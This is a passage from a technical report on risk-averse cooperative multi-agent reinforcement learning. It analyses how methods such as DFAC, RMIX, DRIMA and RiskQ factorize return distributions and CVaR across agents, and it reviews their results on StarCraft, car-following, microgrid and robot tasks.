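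A small N approximates the tail poorly. An agent that loses 10 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of 8 at the 5% level. With N = 20, the worst slice stores only the 97.5% quantile of the loss, which is 10, so the estimated CVaR is 10 instead of 8. Implicit quantile networks, a later design, take the quantile level as an input and can estimate the quantile at any level.

### Averages add, but distributions need an assumption

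The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, regardless of how the parts depend on each other, and VDN relies on this fact. But the three teams in the report's first example have the same average loss and different CVaRs, because their failures coincide to different degrees. Any rule that builds a team's return distribution from individual distributions alone must therefore assume something about how the agents' returns depend on each other.

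Sun, Lee and Lee (2021), in *DFAC Framework*, proposed a way to do this, and Sun, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it. The 2023 paper considers two assumptions. One is that the agents' parts are independent, in which case the probability of each total comes from adding up all the combinations that produce it. The other leads to a quantile mixture, which adds the agents' quantile functions level by level:

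quantile_team(p) = β₁ × quantile₁(p) + … + βₙ × quantileₙ(p), with no β below zero.

The versions that Sun and colleagues tested set every β to 1. The quantile mixture takes less computation than the independence assumption. In a one-step game with random payoffs, the most flexible version of DFAC earned an average of 8, the best possible, with the quantile mixture and 6 with the independence assumption. The two versions also stored their distributions differently, which may explain part of the gap.

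Adding quantile functions amounts to assuming that the parts are comonotonic, so that every agent has its worst outcomes in the same runs. The proof in the 2021 paper uses a single random number shared by all the agents. The assumption also shows in the results of one test, where the two agents' learned distributions had variances of 6.81 and 5.87. The team's variance would be 12.68 if these were independent and (√6.81 + √5.87)² ≈ 25.33 if they were comonotonic. The learned team variance was 25.30, and the true variance was 29.

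For a single joint action, the assumption causes no error, because training can adjust the parts until their sum matches the team's distribution. For the team whose agents fail independently, each agent's part can be the team's distribution with every loss halved, which gives a loss of 5 in 7.68% of runs and 10 in 0.16%. Adding these parts level by level gives the correct team CVaR of 10.32.

Problems arise when several joint actions include the same individual actions. Suppose each of two agents can either work, with a 4% chance of losing 10, or wait and lose 1 for certain. If both work, their failures are independent.

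| Joint action | Average team loss | True team CVaR | CVaR from the quantile mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One works | 1.4 | 9 | 9 |
| Both work | 0.8 | 10.32 | 16 |

Fitting the first two rows exactly determines every part, and the mixture then treats two working agents as if they always failed together. This overestimates the risk, which is at least a cautious error. In practice, training would spread the error over all three rows.

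### The split into mean and shape

Putting whole distributions through QMIX's network creates a different problem, because it can break IGM. Sun and colleagues give an example with one agent and two actions. One action returns 2 for certain, and the other returns 0 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. If the mixing function is the exponential, which never decreases, the average after mixing is 7.39 for the certain action and 10.54 for the gamble. The agent therefore prefers the certain action, although the gamble has the higher team value.

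DFAC, short for Distributional Value Function Factorization, avoids this by splitting each distribution into its mean and its shape, the deviations from the mean. The means go through VDN's sum or QMIX's network, and the shapes go through the quantile mixture. The QMIX version, DMIX, is

Z_team = M(Q₁, …, Qₙ) + (Z₁ − Q₁) + … + (Zₙ − Qₙ),

where Zᵢ is agent i's return distribution, Qᵢ is its mean and M is QMIX's network. The VDN version, DDN, replaces M with a plain sum. Because the shapes average zero, they can't change which joint action has the best average.

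The distributional version of IGM requires only that the joint action with the best average return consist of the individual actions with the best averages. Sun and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary IGM. DFAC agents therefore learn about the tail of the return distribution but ignore it when they choose actions. In the table above, both agents would work, because doing so has the lowest average loss, even though its CVaR is about five times that of waiting.

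The shape is also still a plain sum, which matters when joint failures do extra damage. Suppose that in the example two working agents now always fail together, and a double failure adds an extra 10 to the loss. The team then loses 30 in 4% of runs, with an average loss of 1.2 and a CVaR of 24. DMIX can learn the right average. But if it also fits the other two rows, its CVaR for this row is only 16.4, so here it underestimates the risk, because M corrects the mean but not the tail.

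Sun and colleagues accept a rough shape because they treat learning it as "an auxiliary task", meaning that predicting the distribution helps the network learn useful features and so estimate averages better. Their results in battles from the video game StarCraft II support this. On the five hardest standard maps, DDN and DMIX each had a higher median win rate over five training runs than the method it extends. With six units against eight, VDN won no battles and DDN won 84%, while QMIX won 13% and DMIX 49%. Results were less consistent on six harder maps that they designed. On one of these, QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, won 78% and its DFAC version won 59%. Win rates and average scores don't measure how bad the worst battles were, so none of this shows that DFAC protects a team from rare large losses.

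### What an agent's learned distribution means

Zᵢ is only a device for choosing actions, so a CVaR computed from it doesn't measure the risk of agent i's own losses. Sunehag and colleagues learn each agent's term from the team's reward and don't require it to match any reward of the agent's own. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this term "can be any arbitrary value in the sum". For example, adding 3 to all of A's scores and subtracting 3 from all of B's changes neither the team's estimated value nor any agent's choice of action.

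The tail risk assigned to each agent also depends on the choice of split. When the independently failing team's distribution is split into halves, each agent's part has a CVaR of 5.16, although each agent's actual losses have a CVaR of 8. Another split gives A the whole distribution and B nothing, for CVaRs of 10.32 and 0. Both splits fit the team's rewards perfectly, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

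Observing many different joint actions leaves fewer ways to divide the team's return, because it shows how the return changes when A works instead of waiting. It still doesn't show who caused the losses. The same losses may follow A's decision to work whether A's work regularly breaks B's equipment or B breaks down by itself whenever the team is busy.

The learned parts sometimes make intuitive sense. In a game where two players fetch objects, Sunehag and colleagues found that each player's value mostly rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries. But this isn't guaranteed, so anyone who needs to know an agent's share of the risk should record actual losses and calculate that agent's Euler charge.

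### What later work kept

Amato counts VDN and QMIX among the most popular value factorization methods, and newer work builds on them and on DFAC. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) extends IGM to a set of possible environments. It shows that VDN's sum meets the extended requirement if the sum holds in every environment in the set. *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without Individual Global Max* (2023) drops IGM and notes that sums and monotonic networks can fail even on simple payoff tables. For risk-averse teams, the most direct successor is Shen, Ma and colleagues' *RiskQ* (2023), which keeps the quantile mixture and quantile regression but has each agent choose by a risk measure instead of the average.

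## When do separate cautious choices add up to the team's cautious choice?

DFAC agents learn how bad the team's worst runs are but still choose actions by the average return. For them to choose cautiously, their separate choices must add up to the choice a cautious planner would make for the whole team. Shen and colleagues call this requirement risk-sensitive IGM (RIGM).

Let ψ(Z) be the score that a risk measure gives to a return distribution Z, with higher scores better. For CVaR at the 5% level, ψ(Z) is the average return over the worst 5% of runs, which is the CVaR of the losses with its sign reversed. RIGM requires

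argmax ψ(Z_team(h, u)) = (argmax ψ(Z₁(h₁, u₁)), …, argmax ψ(Zₙ(hₙ, uₙ))).

The same ψ appears on both sides and for every agent. At a tail level of 100%, CVaR is the average, and RIGM becomes the distributional IGM that DFAC satisfies.

IGM and RIGM can require opposite choices. In the earlier example, each of two agents can work and risk losing 10, or wait and lose 1 for certain. The average team loss is lowest if both work, but the team's CVaR at 5% is lowest if both wait. IGM therefore requires each agent's own score to favour working, while RIGM with CVaR at 5% requires it to favour waiting.

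Like IGM, RIGM only makes the agents' choices agree with the learned team distribution, which can be wrong. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies RIGM beyond games, to microgrids (small local power networks), because VaR and CVaR do not add up across agents as averages do.

### RMIX gives each agent a CVaR

In *RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), each agent learns its own return distribution and chooses the action with the best CVaR. QMIX's mixing network then combines the agents' CVaRs into one team score, C_team, which never falls when an agent's CVaR improves.

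At every step, a small network compares each agent's current return distribution with its history and picks one of several evenly spaced tail levels for that agent. Qiu and colleagues did this to avoid searching for one level that suits a whole run. The agents have no rewards of their own, so the algorithm uses their CVaRs as stand-in rewards when it trains their individual distributions.

All this caution sits in the agents' scores, but training pulls the team score towards something else. The target for C_team is

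the average of (reward + γ × the best C_team at the next step),

where γ is the discount for delay. This is the ordinary update for average returns. In a task with a single step, the best fit for C_team is simply the team's average reward. In the work-or-wait example, individual scores of −0.4 for working and −1 for waiting fit the averages exactly, so both agents work, just as they would without any CVaR in the algorithm.

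Qiu and colleagues state that C_team is not the team's CVaR. They explain that it is hard to model the team's and the individual agents' distributions together, and that each agent sets its own tail level. Shen and colleagues conclude that RMIX satisfies RIGM only when the risk measure is the average.

### DRIMA separates teammates from the environment

An agent in training faces randomness from the environment and from its teammates, who keep trying out actions it can't see. If a teammate's random move ruins a good plan, the agent may wrongly conclude that its own part in the plan was bad. Unlike the environment, teammates can learn to do better. *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives agents a separate risk setting for each source. An agent can then be optimistic about its teammates and neutral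 or cautious about the environment.

In their slides, *DRIMA*, Son, Kim and colleagues describe a method of the same name that trains two estimators. The first takes the full state and all agents' actions as input and learns the distribution of the team's return, using the risk level for the environment. The second learns from the first and combines one function per agent, using the risk level for teammates. After training, each agent needs only its own function.

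According to Shen and colleagues, the second estimator puts the agents' quantiles through QMIX's network M, one level at a time:

quantile_team(p) = M(quantile₁(p), …, quantileₙ(p)).

M can be nonlinear, which can cause a conflict that DFAC tries to avoid by separating the mean from the shape. Shen and colleagues give a counterexample in which M adds the cubes of its inputs. Two agents each choose between X, which always returns 3, and Y, which returns 5 or 0 with equal probability.

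| Joint action | Average of each agent's own part | Average team return after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Both X | 3 and 3 | 54 |
| One X, one Y | 3 and 2.5 | 89.5 |
| Both Y | 2.5 and 2.5 | 125 |

Each agent prefers X, but the team's modelled return is highest when both choose Y. Cubing turns 3 into 27 and 5 into 125, so mixing gives Y's good outcome much more weight.

This counterexample uses a tail level of 100%, where CVaR is the average, so we can learn little from it about caution. But the conflict also appears at a tail level of 5% if Y returns 0 in only 2.5% of runs and 5 in the rest. The worst 5% of Y's outcomes then average 2.5, and each agent still prefers X. The worst 5% of team outcomes average 125 if both agents choose Y and 54 if both choose X.

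VaR doesn't have this problem because it depends on only one quantile, and M never reverses the order of two values of the same quantile. Shen and colleagues prove that a variant of their method that mixes quantiles in this way satisfies RIGM for VaR. CVaR averages several quantiles after the mixing, and a curved M changes how much each of them counts. DRIMA might still learn an M that is straight enough to avoid the conflict, but its design doesn't ensure this.

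### RiskQ adds quantiles at equal levels

Shen and colleagues' algorithm, RiskQ, removes the curve by applying DFAC's quantile mixture to the whole return distribution, not just its shape. Each quantile of the team's return is a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles at the same level, with nonnegative weights k₁ to kₙ. The agents choose by ψ instead of the average.

RIGM then follows for VaR and for every distortion risk measure. A distortion measure is a weighted average of quantiles,

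ψ(Z) = ∫ w(p) × quantile(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1,

where the weights w(p) are never negative and integrate to 1. Because p runs here from the lowest return to the highest, CVaR has a weight of 1/α for p below α and 0 elsewhere. RiskQ's default is the Wang measure with a parameter of 0.75, which counts every outcome but gives more weight to bad ones. The worst 5% of outcomes get 18.5% of the weight, and the best 5% get less than 1%.

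Substituting the weighted sum into the formula for ψ gives

ψ(Z_team) = ∫ w(p) × [k₁ × quantile₁(p) + … + kₙ × quantileₙ(p)] dp
= k₁ × ψ(Z₁) + … + kₙ × ψ(Zₙ).

Each term depends on only one agent's action and no k is negative, so the total is highest when every agent picks the action with its own highest ψ, as RIGM requires. For VaR the argument is shorter because ψ is a single quantile, and the mixture already makes the team's quantile a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles. The k's may vary between situations, but the proof requires them to be the same across the joint actions being compared and, for distortion measures, across the levels p.

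In the implementation, each agent's network reads its history of observations and actions and outputs 32 quantiles for every available action. A second network sets the k's. Training uses the quantile regression described earlier, except that each agent's best next action is the one with the highest ψ.

Letting a network set the weights seems to help, since the agents did worse in most of the tests when Shen and colleagues fixed every weight k at 1. RIGM also holds with fixed weights, so the gap must come from how well the model fits or how easily it trains.

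### What a sum of cautious scores leaves out

The last line of the proof also shows a limitation. RiskQ models team CVaR as a weighted sum of individual CVaRs, as if all the agents had their worst outcomes in the same runs. As with DFAC, training can still fit the team's distribution for any single joint action. But in a sum, the effect of A's choice can't depend on what B does, and whether that matters depends on the task.

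Using an additive model does no harm in the work-or-wait example. If A works instead of waiting, the team's CVaR rises by 7 when B waits and by only 1.32 when B works. An additive model has to use one number for both cases, such as their average, 4.16. Its estimates of team CVaR are then wrong, but A is right to wait in either case, so both agents wait.

In the next example, which is this report's own analysis, agents who make separate cautious choices can miss the team's cautious choice. Agents A and B each choose between two routes, North and South. Each route closes in 4% of runs, independently of the other, and every agent on a closed route loses 10. The table shows the team's CVaR at the 5% level.

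| | B takes North | B takes South |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes North** | 16 | 10.32 |
| **A takes South** | 10.32 | 16 |

Agents on the same route always fail together, losing a combined 20 in 4% of runs, while agents on different routes fail independently. The choice of routes affects only how often their failures coincide. Each agent has an average loss of 0.4 and a CVaR of 8 whichever route it takes, so neither figure gives it a reason to prefer one.

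If A moves from North to South, team CVaR falls by 5.68 when B is on North and rises by 5.68 when B is on South. These effects cancel if the training data contain all four joint actions equally often. The additive model with the smallest squared error then predicts 13.16 for every joint action, which gives neither agent a reason to separate.

RiskQ fits quantiles rather than CVaRs, and the quantile regression loss gives a slightly different number. One of its best fits is flat at 14.16, the CVaR of all the runs pooled. Other fits have the same loss but make both agents prefer the same route. A flat fit can also lead both agents to take the same route, because Shen and colleagues break ties by choosing the action with the smallest index. If both agents list North first, both take North, and the team has a CVaR of 16.

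Scores that favour North for A and South for B would satisfy RIGM, because that pair is one of the team's two safest joint actions, so RIGM itself doesn't cause the failure here. QMIX's network couldn't represent this table either, because A's better route depends on B's choice.

### How uneven exploration can separate the agents

In practice, training data rarely include every joint action equally often. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) and *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both analyse factorized learning with a squared error that weights each joint action by how often the agents play it. A model that can't fit the whole table therefore fits the common joint actions best, and what the agents learn depends partly on which actions they already play often.

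Suppose A takes North in 40% of runs and B takes it in 60%, independently. When A takes North, it meets B there 60% of the time, so the team's CVaR averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 10.32 = 13.73. When A takes South, the average is 12.59. A's fitted score therefore favours South, and the same calculation for B favours North. Each agent then takes its preferred route more often, which strengthens the other's preference, until they end up on different routes.

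If both agents lean towards North instead, both learn to favour South and may meet again there, so a shared preference tends to reverse. A difference between the agents tends to grow. RiskQ's agents start by acting entirely at random and cut random actions to 5% over the first 100,000 steps, so the early data are close to even and the first imbalance has to arise by chance. Closures occur in only 4% of runs, which makes the estimates noisy enough for this to happen.

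So RiskQ might well find separate routes even though its model can't represent why they are safer. Whether it does depends on the order of events in training, and the RIGM proof doesn't guarantee it. A designer who already knows that the routes fail independently would do better to assign the agents to different ones.

### Does the restriction matter in practice?

Shen and colleagues tested whether the additive form holds RiskQ back. They built three more flexible variants and compared them on StarCraft II battle maps:

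- RiskQ-QMIX replaces the weighted sum with QMIX's network.
- RiskQ-Residual keeps the weighted sum and adds a correction, which is never positive, to every joint action except the one the agents currently consider best.
- RiskQ-Residual-QMIX combines the two changes.

None of the variants did well on the four maps. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the restriction does not significantly affect RiskQ's performance.

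That reply is reasonable for these maps but weak for a problem like the two routes. RiskQ-QMIX still can't represent a table in which A's better choice depends on B's, so only the two residual variants test whether that ability helps. Of those, only RiskQ-Residual ran with the Wang measure that RiskQ normally uses. The other variants used VaR at tail levels of 20% and 60%, because mixing through QMIX's network satisfies RIGM only for VaR. A flexible model is also harder to train, so training problems may have hidden any benefit. Finally, the score was the share of battles won, and a team can win most battles without ever facing a choice between failing together and failing separately.

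In another experiment, Shen and colleagues tested whether the agents need to share a risk measure by making about half of them use a different one from the default. The different measure was the best possible outcome in one version, the average outcome in another, and CVaR with a tail level of 20% in a third. Performance dropped in all three versions on most of the tasks. It did not visibly drop on one simple map with two agents, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the map was too easy to reveal a difference.

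Shen and colleagues then tested a team of three agents against five enemies, giving each agent a different measure. One agent judged actions by their best outcome, one by their average outcome, and one by the Wang measure. The team did clearly worse than ordinary RiskQ. It also did worse when the training targets used the Wang measure for every agent and the agents used different measures only when choosing actions. Shen and colleagues explain this with a combat example, in which an agent that doubts its teammates runs away from a fight the team could win.

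The drop fits their argument that RIGM matters, but an agent that considers only the best outcome may also fight badly whoever its teammates are. Isolating the effect of the mismatch would require comparing each mixed team with teams that use each of its measures throughout. Shen and colleagues did vary the measure for whole teams in a separate test, and found that the choice could affect performance.

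### Caution about the environment itself

RIGM deals with chance in an environment whose probabilities the agents can learn. A team may also face an environment that differs from its training simulator. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* covers that case with distributionally robust IGM (DrIGM). The designer specifies a set of possible environments, and the value of a joint action is its lowest average return across that set. DrIGM requires that when each agent separately chooses its best action under this worst-case approach, those actions together form the team's best joint action.

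This problem resembles CVaR, which equals the highest average loss that can result from changing the probabilities of the scenarios, provided that no scenario becomes more than 1/α times as likely. At the 5% level the limit is a factor of 20, so a 4% chance of losing 10 can grow to 80%, which gives a CVaR of 8. Two agents that compute their CVaRs separately may change the probabilities in different ways, but the team's CVaR has to use the same change for both.

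The DrIGM paper gives an example of what goes wrong when each agent guards against its own worst case. Agents A and B each choose X or Y, and the true environment is either P₁ or P₂. Values are returns, so higher is better.

| A, B | Team value in P₁ | Team value in P₂ | Worst case | Sum of separately cautious scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| X, Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
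| Y, X | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y, Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In both environments, the team's value is the sum of one score per agent. A's score for X is 0 in P₁ and 0.2 in P₂, so a cautious A uses 0. B's score for X is 0.7 in P₁ and 0.5 in P₂, so a cautious B uses 0.5. Together they value (X, X) at 0.5, although it is worth 0.7 in either environment, because A assumes P₁ while B assumes P₂, and only one can be true. The same mistake lowers the value of (Y, Y) to 0.5. The agents therefore choose (Y, X), which can return as little as 0.6, when they could have guaranteed 0.7 with (X, X).

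The proposed remedy is for all agents to take their scores from one shared environment, the one that is worst for the team at its best cautious joint action. The paper proves DrIGM on this basis, but the proof holds only if a single environment is worst for every joint action, and neither P₁ nor P₂ is. If both agents use P₁, they choose (Y, X) again. If both use P₂, they choose (X, Y), which has a worst case of only 0.4.

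The paper's formal setup avoids this by letting the consequences of each joint action vary separately. The set of environments then also includes one with the values in the worst-case column, which is the worst environment for every joint action. But with those values, as with the two routes, A does better with X if B plays X and better with Y if B plays Y, so no sum of individual scores can reproduce them.

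One of the two training methods in the paper is very simple. It assumes that with probability ρ anything at all may happen next, and that the worst possibility is a dead end worth nothing. The training target becomes

reward + γ × (1 − ρ) × the value of the next step.

This is effectively ordinary VDN or QMIX with a smaller discount factor. It also meets the condition above, because the dead end is the worst outcome that can follow any joint action. The other method allows a limited shift of probability between outcomes and trains an extra network to estimate the worst shift.

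The experiments trained heating and cooling controllers for a simulated building and then changed the climate and the season. The method that shifts probability raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.63 for VDN, from 0.48 to 0.52 for QMIX and from 0.65 to 0.73 for QTRAN. On a StarCraft map with noise in the observed enemy positions, the simpler method raised the win rate for small values of ρ and lowered it for large ones.

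These gains come from preparing for a changed environment, and DrIGM still scores each environment by its average return. If the set contains only one environment, DrIGM is the same as IGM.

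## How well do risk-averse team learners work, and what limits them?

In most published comparisons, risk-averse team learners beat methods that only maximise the average return. But these comparisons usually measure average return or the share of battles won, and both can improve even if the worst runs don't. None of the studies below varied how often the agents' failures coincide, so they can't show whether a risk-averse team stays safe when its members start to fail together.

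### Cliffs and cars

In cliff navigation, two agents cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a fall by either agent carries a penalty of 100 and ends the run. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a systematic review, reports state-of-the-art results for RMIX on this task. Shen and colleagues compared RiskQ with RMIX, DRIMA and other methods on 4-by-11 and 4-by-15 grids, training each method at least five times with different random seeds. RiskQ reached the best possible return on both grids, ahead of RMIX and DRIMA.

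This shows that RiskQ learns the task well, but it is a weak test of caution. The rules Shen and colleagues describe include no random events, so a team that has learned a good route never falls, and the same route is best for both the average and CVaR. The task also can't show the harm of simultaneous failures, because a second fall adds no penalty. If each agent's fall rate stayed the same, a team whose agents always fell together would even look safer, because fewer of its runs would include a fall.

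Shen and colleagues also designed a car-following task, in which two cars earn rewards for staying within sight of each other and for reaching a goal together. A penalty at every step encourages speed, but cars that exceed a speed limit may crash. RiskQ had the highest returns and the fewest crashes in both versions of the task, and it learned to avoid all crashes sooner than the other methods.

Crash counts reflect rare losses more directly than average return does, but neither version shows that risk aversion prevents crashes that a team maximizing average return would have risked. In one version, speeding always caused a crash, so a team maximizing average return also had a clear reason to avoid it. In the other, the chance of a crash grew with the excess speed, but RiskQ used average return as its risk measure.

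### StarCraft with erratic teammates

Qiu and colleagues trained RMIX five times on each of six StarCraft maps and played 32 test battles after every 10,000 training steps. RMIX generally won more often than the nine earlier methods they tested, including VDN and QMIX. On one map, six agents face 24 enemies in two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. RMIX levelled off after about 5 million training steps on this map, while MAVEN, a method designed for exploration, took more than 7 million. These results cover winning and learning speed, but 32 battles are too few to measure a tail, since the worst 5% is only 1.6 battles.

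Caution can raise the win rate for reasons that have little to do with rare losses. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and Qiu and colleagues show that a smaller tail level reduces this overestimation. They also report that RMIX did well against QMIX on two maps with tail levels fixed at values from 10% to 100%. At 100%, CVaR is the average, so some of the benefit may come from learning distributions, as it did for DFAC.

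Son and colleagues tested DRIMA in harder conditions, including battles in which some teammates acted randomly or worked against the team. They report that DRIMA still performed well where earlier methods learned poor behaviour. According to the 2024 review, DRIMA did best when it was risk-neutral about the environment and optimistic about teammates, so its most successful setting was not risk-averse. The review also describes a learner that converged faster when it sought risk. Evidently, a risk measure can improve average performance whether it leads the learner to avoid risk or to seek it.

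Shen and colleagues repeated three of DRIMA's tests on a map where three agents fight five enemies:

- In the explorative test, agents kept trying random actions for longer during training.
- In the dilemmatic test, the team also lost reward when its own units took damage, which can tempt agents into avoiding the fight.
- In the random test, one trained agent acted randomly half the time.

RiskQ had the highest win rate in all three. On standard maps it also beat a version that chose actions by average return. Shen and colleagues suggest that cautious agents survive longer, which helps them win. They measured risk on two maps, where RiskQ's objective, the Wang measure of the return, improved gradually during training. That measure depends on ordinary battles as well as bad ones, so it can improve even if the worst outcomes stay the same.

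Making one teammate erratic causes that agent to fail more often, but doesn't test what happens when two agents fail at once. An experimenter could test this by making two agents erratic for half of each battle and comparing battles where their erratic periods coincide with battles where they alternate. Each agent would be equally unreliable in both cases.

### Microgrids and robots

*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* is the clearest exception to the reliance on averages, because it reports the CVaR of a team loss. Three microgrids each have solar panels, a battery, a gas turbine and homes to supply. Together they may draw at most 900 kW from the main grid, and if they need more, some customers lose power. The risk depends on whether high demands occur at the same time, since a microgrid can safely draw 500 kW if the others need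 little, but not if they need 500 kW too.

The study adds RiskQ's weighted sum of quantiles to MAPPO, a method that adjusts each agent's action probabilities directly. A further version gives the agents a shared memory, so each can use information from the others' observations while operating. The tail level is 10%.

| Method | Total cost (yuan) | CVaR of unserved energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 174,817 | 687.17 |
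| MAPPO | 173,537 | 470.51 |
| MAPPO with the quantile sum | 178,235 | 68.93 |
| MAPPO with the quantile sum and shared memory | 176,677 | 72.74 |

The quantile sum cut the CVaR of unserved energy by 85% and raised the cost by 2.7%. With shared memory, the cost rose by only 1.8% and the CVaR was nearly as low. The cautious agents charged batteries and ran turbines earlier in the day, before the evening peak.

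This is good evidence that a team can greatly reduce tail losses while giving up little, though it rests on few bad weeks. The researchers simulated 1,000 scenarios and grouped similar ones to leave 20 for training and 20 for testing. Such grouping tends to smooth out extremes. The worst 10% of 20 equally likely scenarios is only two. The CVaR formula pairs every solar profile with every demand profile, which gives 400 combinations, but these come from only 20 profiles of each kind. The table also gives single values, with no spread across training runs.

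The lower CVaR probably comes from the algorithm's use of the cautious value as a stand-in for some future rewards. The paper's convergence proof leaves out this use, so it doesn't explain the improvement. The proof treats the cautious value only as a baseline, a number subtracted from outcomes to reduce noise without changing what the agents learn on average. It concludes that training reaches a local optimum of the expected return, in which case the caution would have no lasting effect.

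Aydın and Ceran (2026) study robots that share a few radio channels. In their method, *MASK*, each robot scores how useful its latest observation would be to the others, and a central scheduler lets the highest-scoring robots transmit. In one test, five robots in two groups had to reach a goal at different set times. With QMIX and RiskQ, which used no messages, an average of 0.2 to 0.6 groups succeeded. With MASK, both groups succeeded when four robots could transmit at a time, and about 1.9 did when the channel lost 30% of the scores. MASK did nearly as well with two channels as with full communication. For this task, then, missing information mattered more than the choice of risk measure.

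MASK also earned high, stable returns in the car-following task with only one of the two cars transmitting at a time. But Aydın and Ceran scored that task by the average of ten runs and report no crash count. Ten runs include, on average, only half a run from the worst 5%. In their formulation, the weights in MASK's quantile sum can differ between quantile levels. The proof that RiskQ satisfies RIGM for CVaR requires the same weights at every level, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to MASK.

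### Reaching agreement without a central trainer

The methods so far rely on a central trainer that sees data from the whole team. Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with messages between neighbours. Every agent sees the full state and the chosen action but only its own costs. The objective is the CVaR of the discounted cost averaged over agents, so it does count coinciding losses. Each agent updates its estimate by

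new estimate = old estimate + a × (own cost + discounted risk of what follows − old estimate) − b × (sum of its differences from its neighbours' estimates).

The first correction uses the agent's own experience, and the second moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours. Both step sizes shrink over time, but in the proof the first, a, shrinks faster than the second, b, so the second correction increasingly outweighs the first. Al Maruf and colleagues prove that all the agents' estimates eventually agree.

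The experiment tested the method with 40 agents, each linked to two neighbours, in an environment with two states and two actions. The agents' estimates converged, and they rose as the tail level fell, as they should for costs. The convergence plots use a tail level of 70%, which leaves out only the best 30% of outcomes. The agents acted at random throughout, so the experiment didn't measure cautious behaviour or actual tail losses. The reported step sizes also fall outside the range the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't explain the observed agreement.

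### Few runs reach the tail

At the 1% tail level, 1,000 runs give only ten tail outcomes, and a team's most damaging outcomes can be rarer still. In the earlier team whose agents fail independently, both agents lose 10 in 0.16% of runs, so a batch of 1,000 runs contains 1.6 double failures on average, and about one batch in five contains none. The estimated CVaR is the average loss over the ten worst runs, which equals 10 plus the number of double failures. The true CVaR is 11.6, but most batches give estimates between 10 and 13. If double failures became twice as common, the true CVaR would rise to 13.2, yet about 60% of batches would still give an estimate of 13 or less.

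The problem remains even when a method stores a whole distribution. RiskQ and the microgrid method keep 32 quantiles, which divide the outcomes into slices of about 3% each, so the worst 1% is less than a third of one slice.

The shortage also slows training. A common way to train for CVaR is a policy gradient, which runs the current behaviour N times and adjusts it by

(1/(αN)) × the sum over the worst α share of runs of (return − q) × (the change that makes that run's actions more likely),

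where q is the return at the edge of the tail. Runs below q have a negative factor, so their actions become less likely. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, point out that this discards all the other runs, and the agent never learns from the successful ones. The adjustment can even vanish. In the earlier team whose agents never fail together, all of the worst 5% of runs have a return of exactly −10. Then q is also −10, every difference is zero, and the failures teach the agents nothing.

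Luo and Delage's remedy uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. They maximise

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × the average of the tail quantiles,

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two parts are equal, so the objective is unchanged, but the algorithm can improve them in different ways. Unlike CVaR, a single quantile has an update that works step by step and learns from every run. In tasks where one can check whether the agent behaves cautiously, the method substantially outperformed the plain CVaR gradient and consistently beat other existing methods. These are gains for a single agent, and a team version would still need to divide the quantiles among its members.

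Luo and Delage also describe other remedies. One is to train more often on dangerous scenarios, which requires some control over the simulator's randomness. Another is to cap each run's return at the edge of the tail and spread the capped return over the run's steps. All runs then contribute to learning, but a very good run counts no more than one that barely escapes the tail.

Another way to estimate the tail is extreme value theory, which fits a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to losses above a high threshold and uses it to estimate rarer ones. With 1,000 runs, one could fit the curve to the worst 100 and use it to estimate the worst ten. This estimate is more precise but relies on the curve being right. The method suits losses that vary smoothly, such as energy shortfalls. It helps less with the two agents above, because a single failure always produces a loss of 10,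 and one can't infer from how often single failures occur how often double failures do.

### A plan can look wrong halfway through

Another difficulty, which more data would not resolve, is that agents act one step at a time while CVaR usually applies to the total loss of a run. Suppose agent B acts first and has a 4% chance of losing 20. Agent A then either works, with an independent 4% chance of losing 10, or waits and loses 1 for certain. The team's loss is the sum of the two agents' losses, and the tail level is 5%.

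| If B lost 20 | If B lost nothing | Team CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| A works | A works | 18.32 |
| A waits | A works | 18.80 |
| A waits | A waits | 17.00 |
| A works | A waits | 16.52 |

The best plan is for A to work after B has a loss and to wait otherwise. Runs in which B loses 20 are among the worst 5% whatever A does. CVaR averages over these runs, so only A's average loss matters there, and that average is 0.4 if A works and 1 if A waits.

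Now suppose B has lost 20, and A recalculates using only the losses still to come. Working has a CVaR of 8 and waiting has a CVaR of 1, so A waits. The plan that was best at the start now looks wrong, although nothing has happened that it didn't allow for. This is called time inconsistency. If A always recalculates this way, the team's CVaR is 17.00 instead of 16.52.

Applying CVaR at each step and combining the results gives another number. For the best plan, A's uncertain loss after B fails has a CVaR of 8, so that branch counts as 28. The CVaR over B's outcomes is then (4% × 28 + 1% × 1) / 5% = 22.6, far above the true 16.52. This method averages the worst outcomes within the worst outcomes, so it is much more cautious than a 5% tail level suggests.

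RiskQ's agents choose each action by the risk of the remaining return, so with CVaR at 5% they would wait in both cases. Shen and colleagues tried combining RiskQ with an update that Lim and Malik designed for the CVaR of the total return, but the combination performed poorly.

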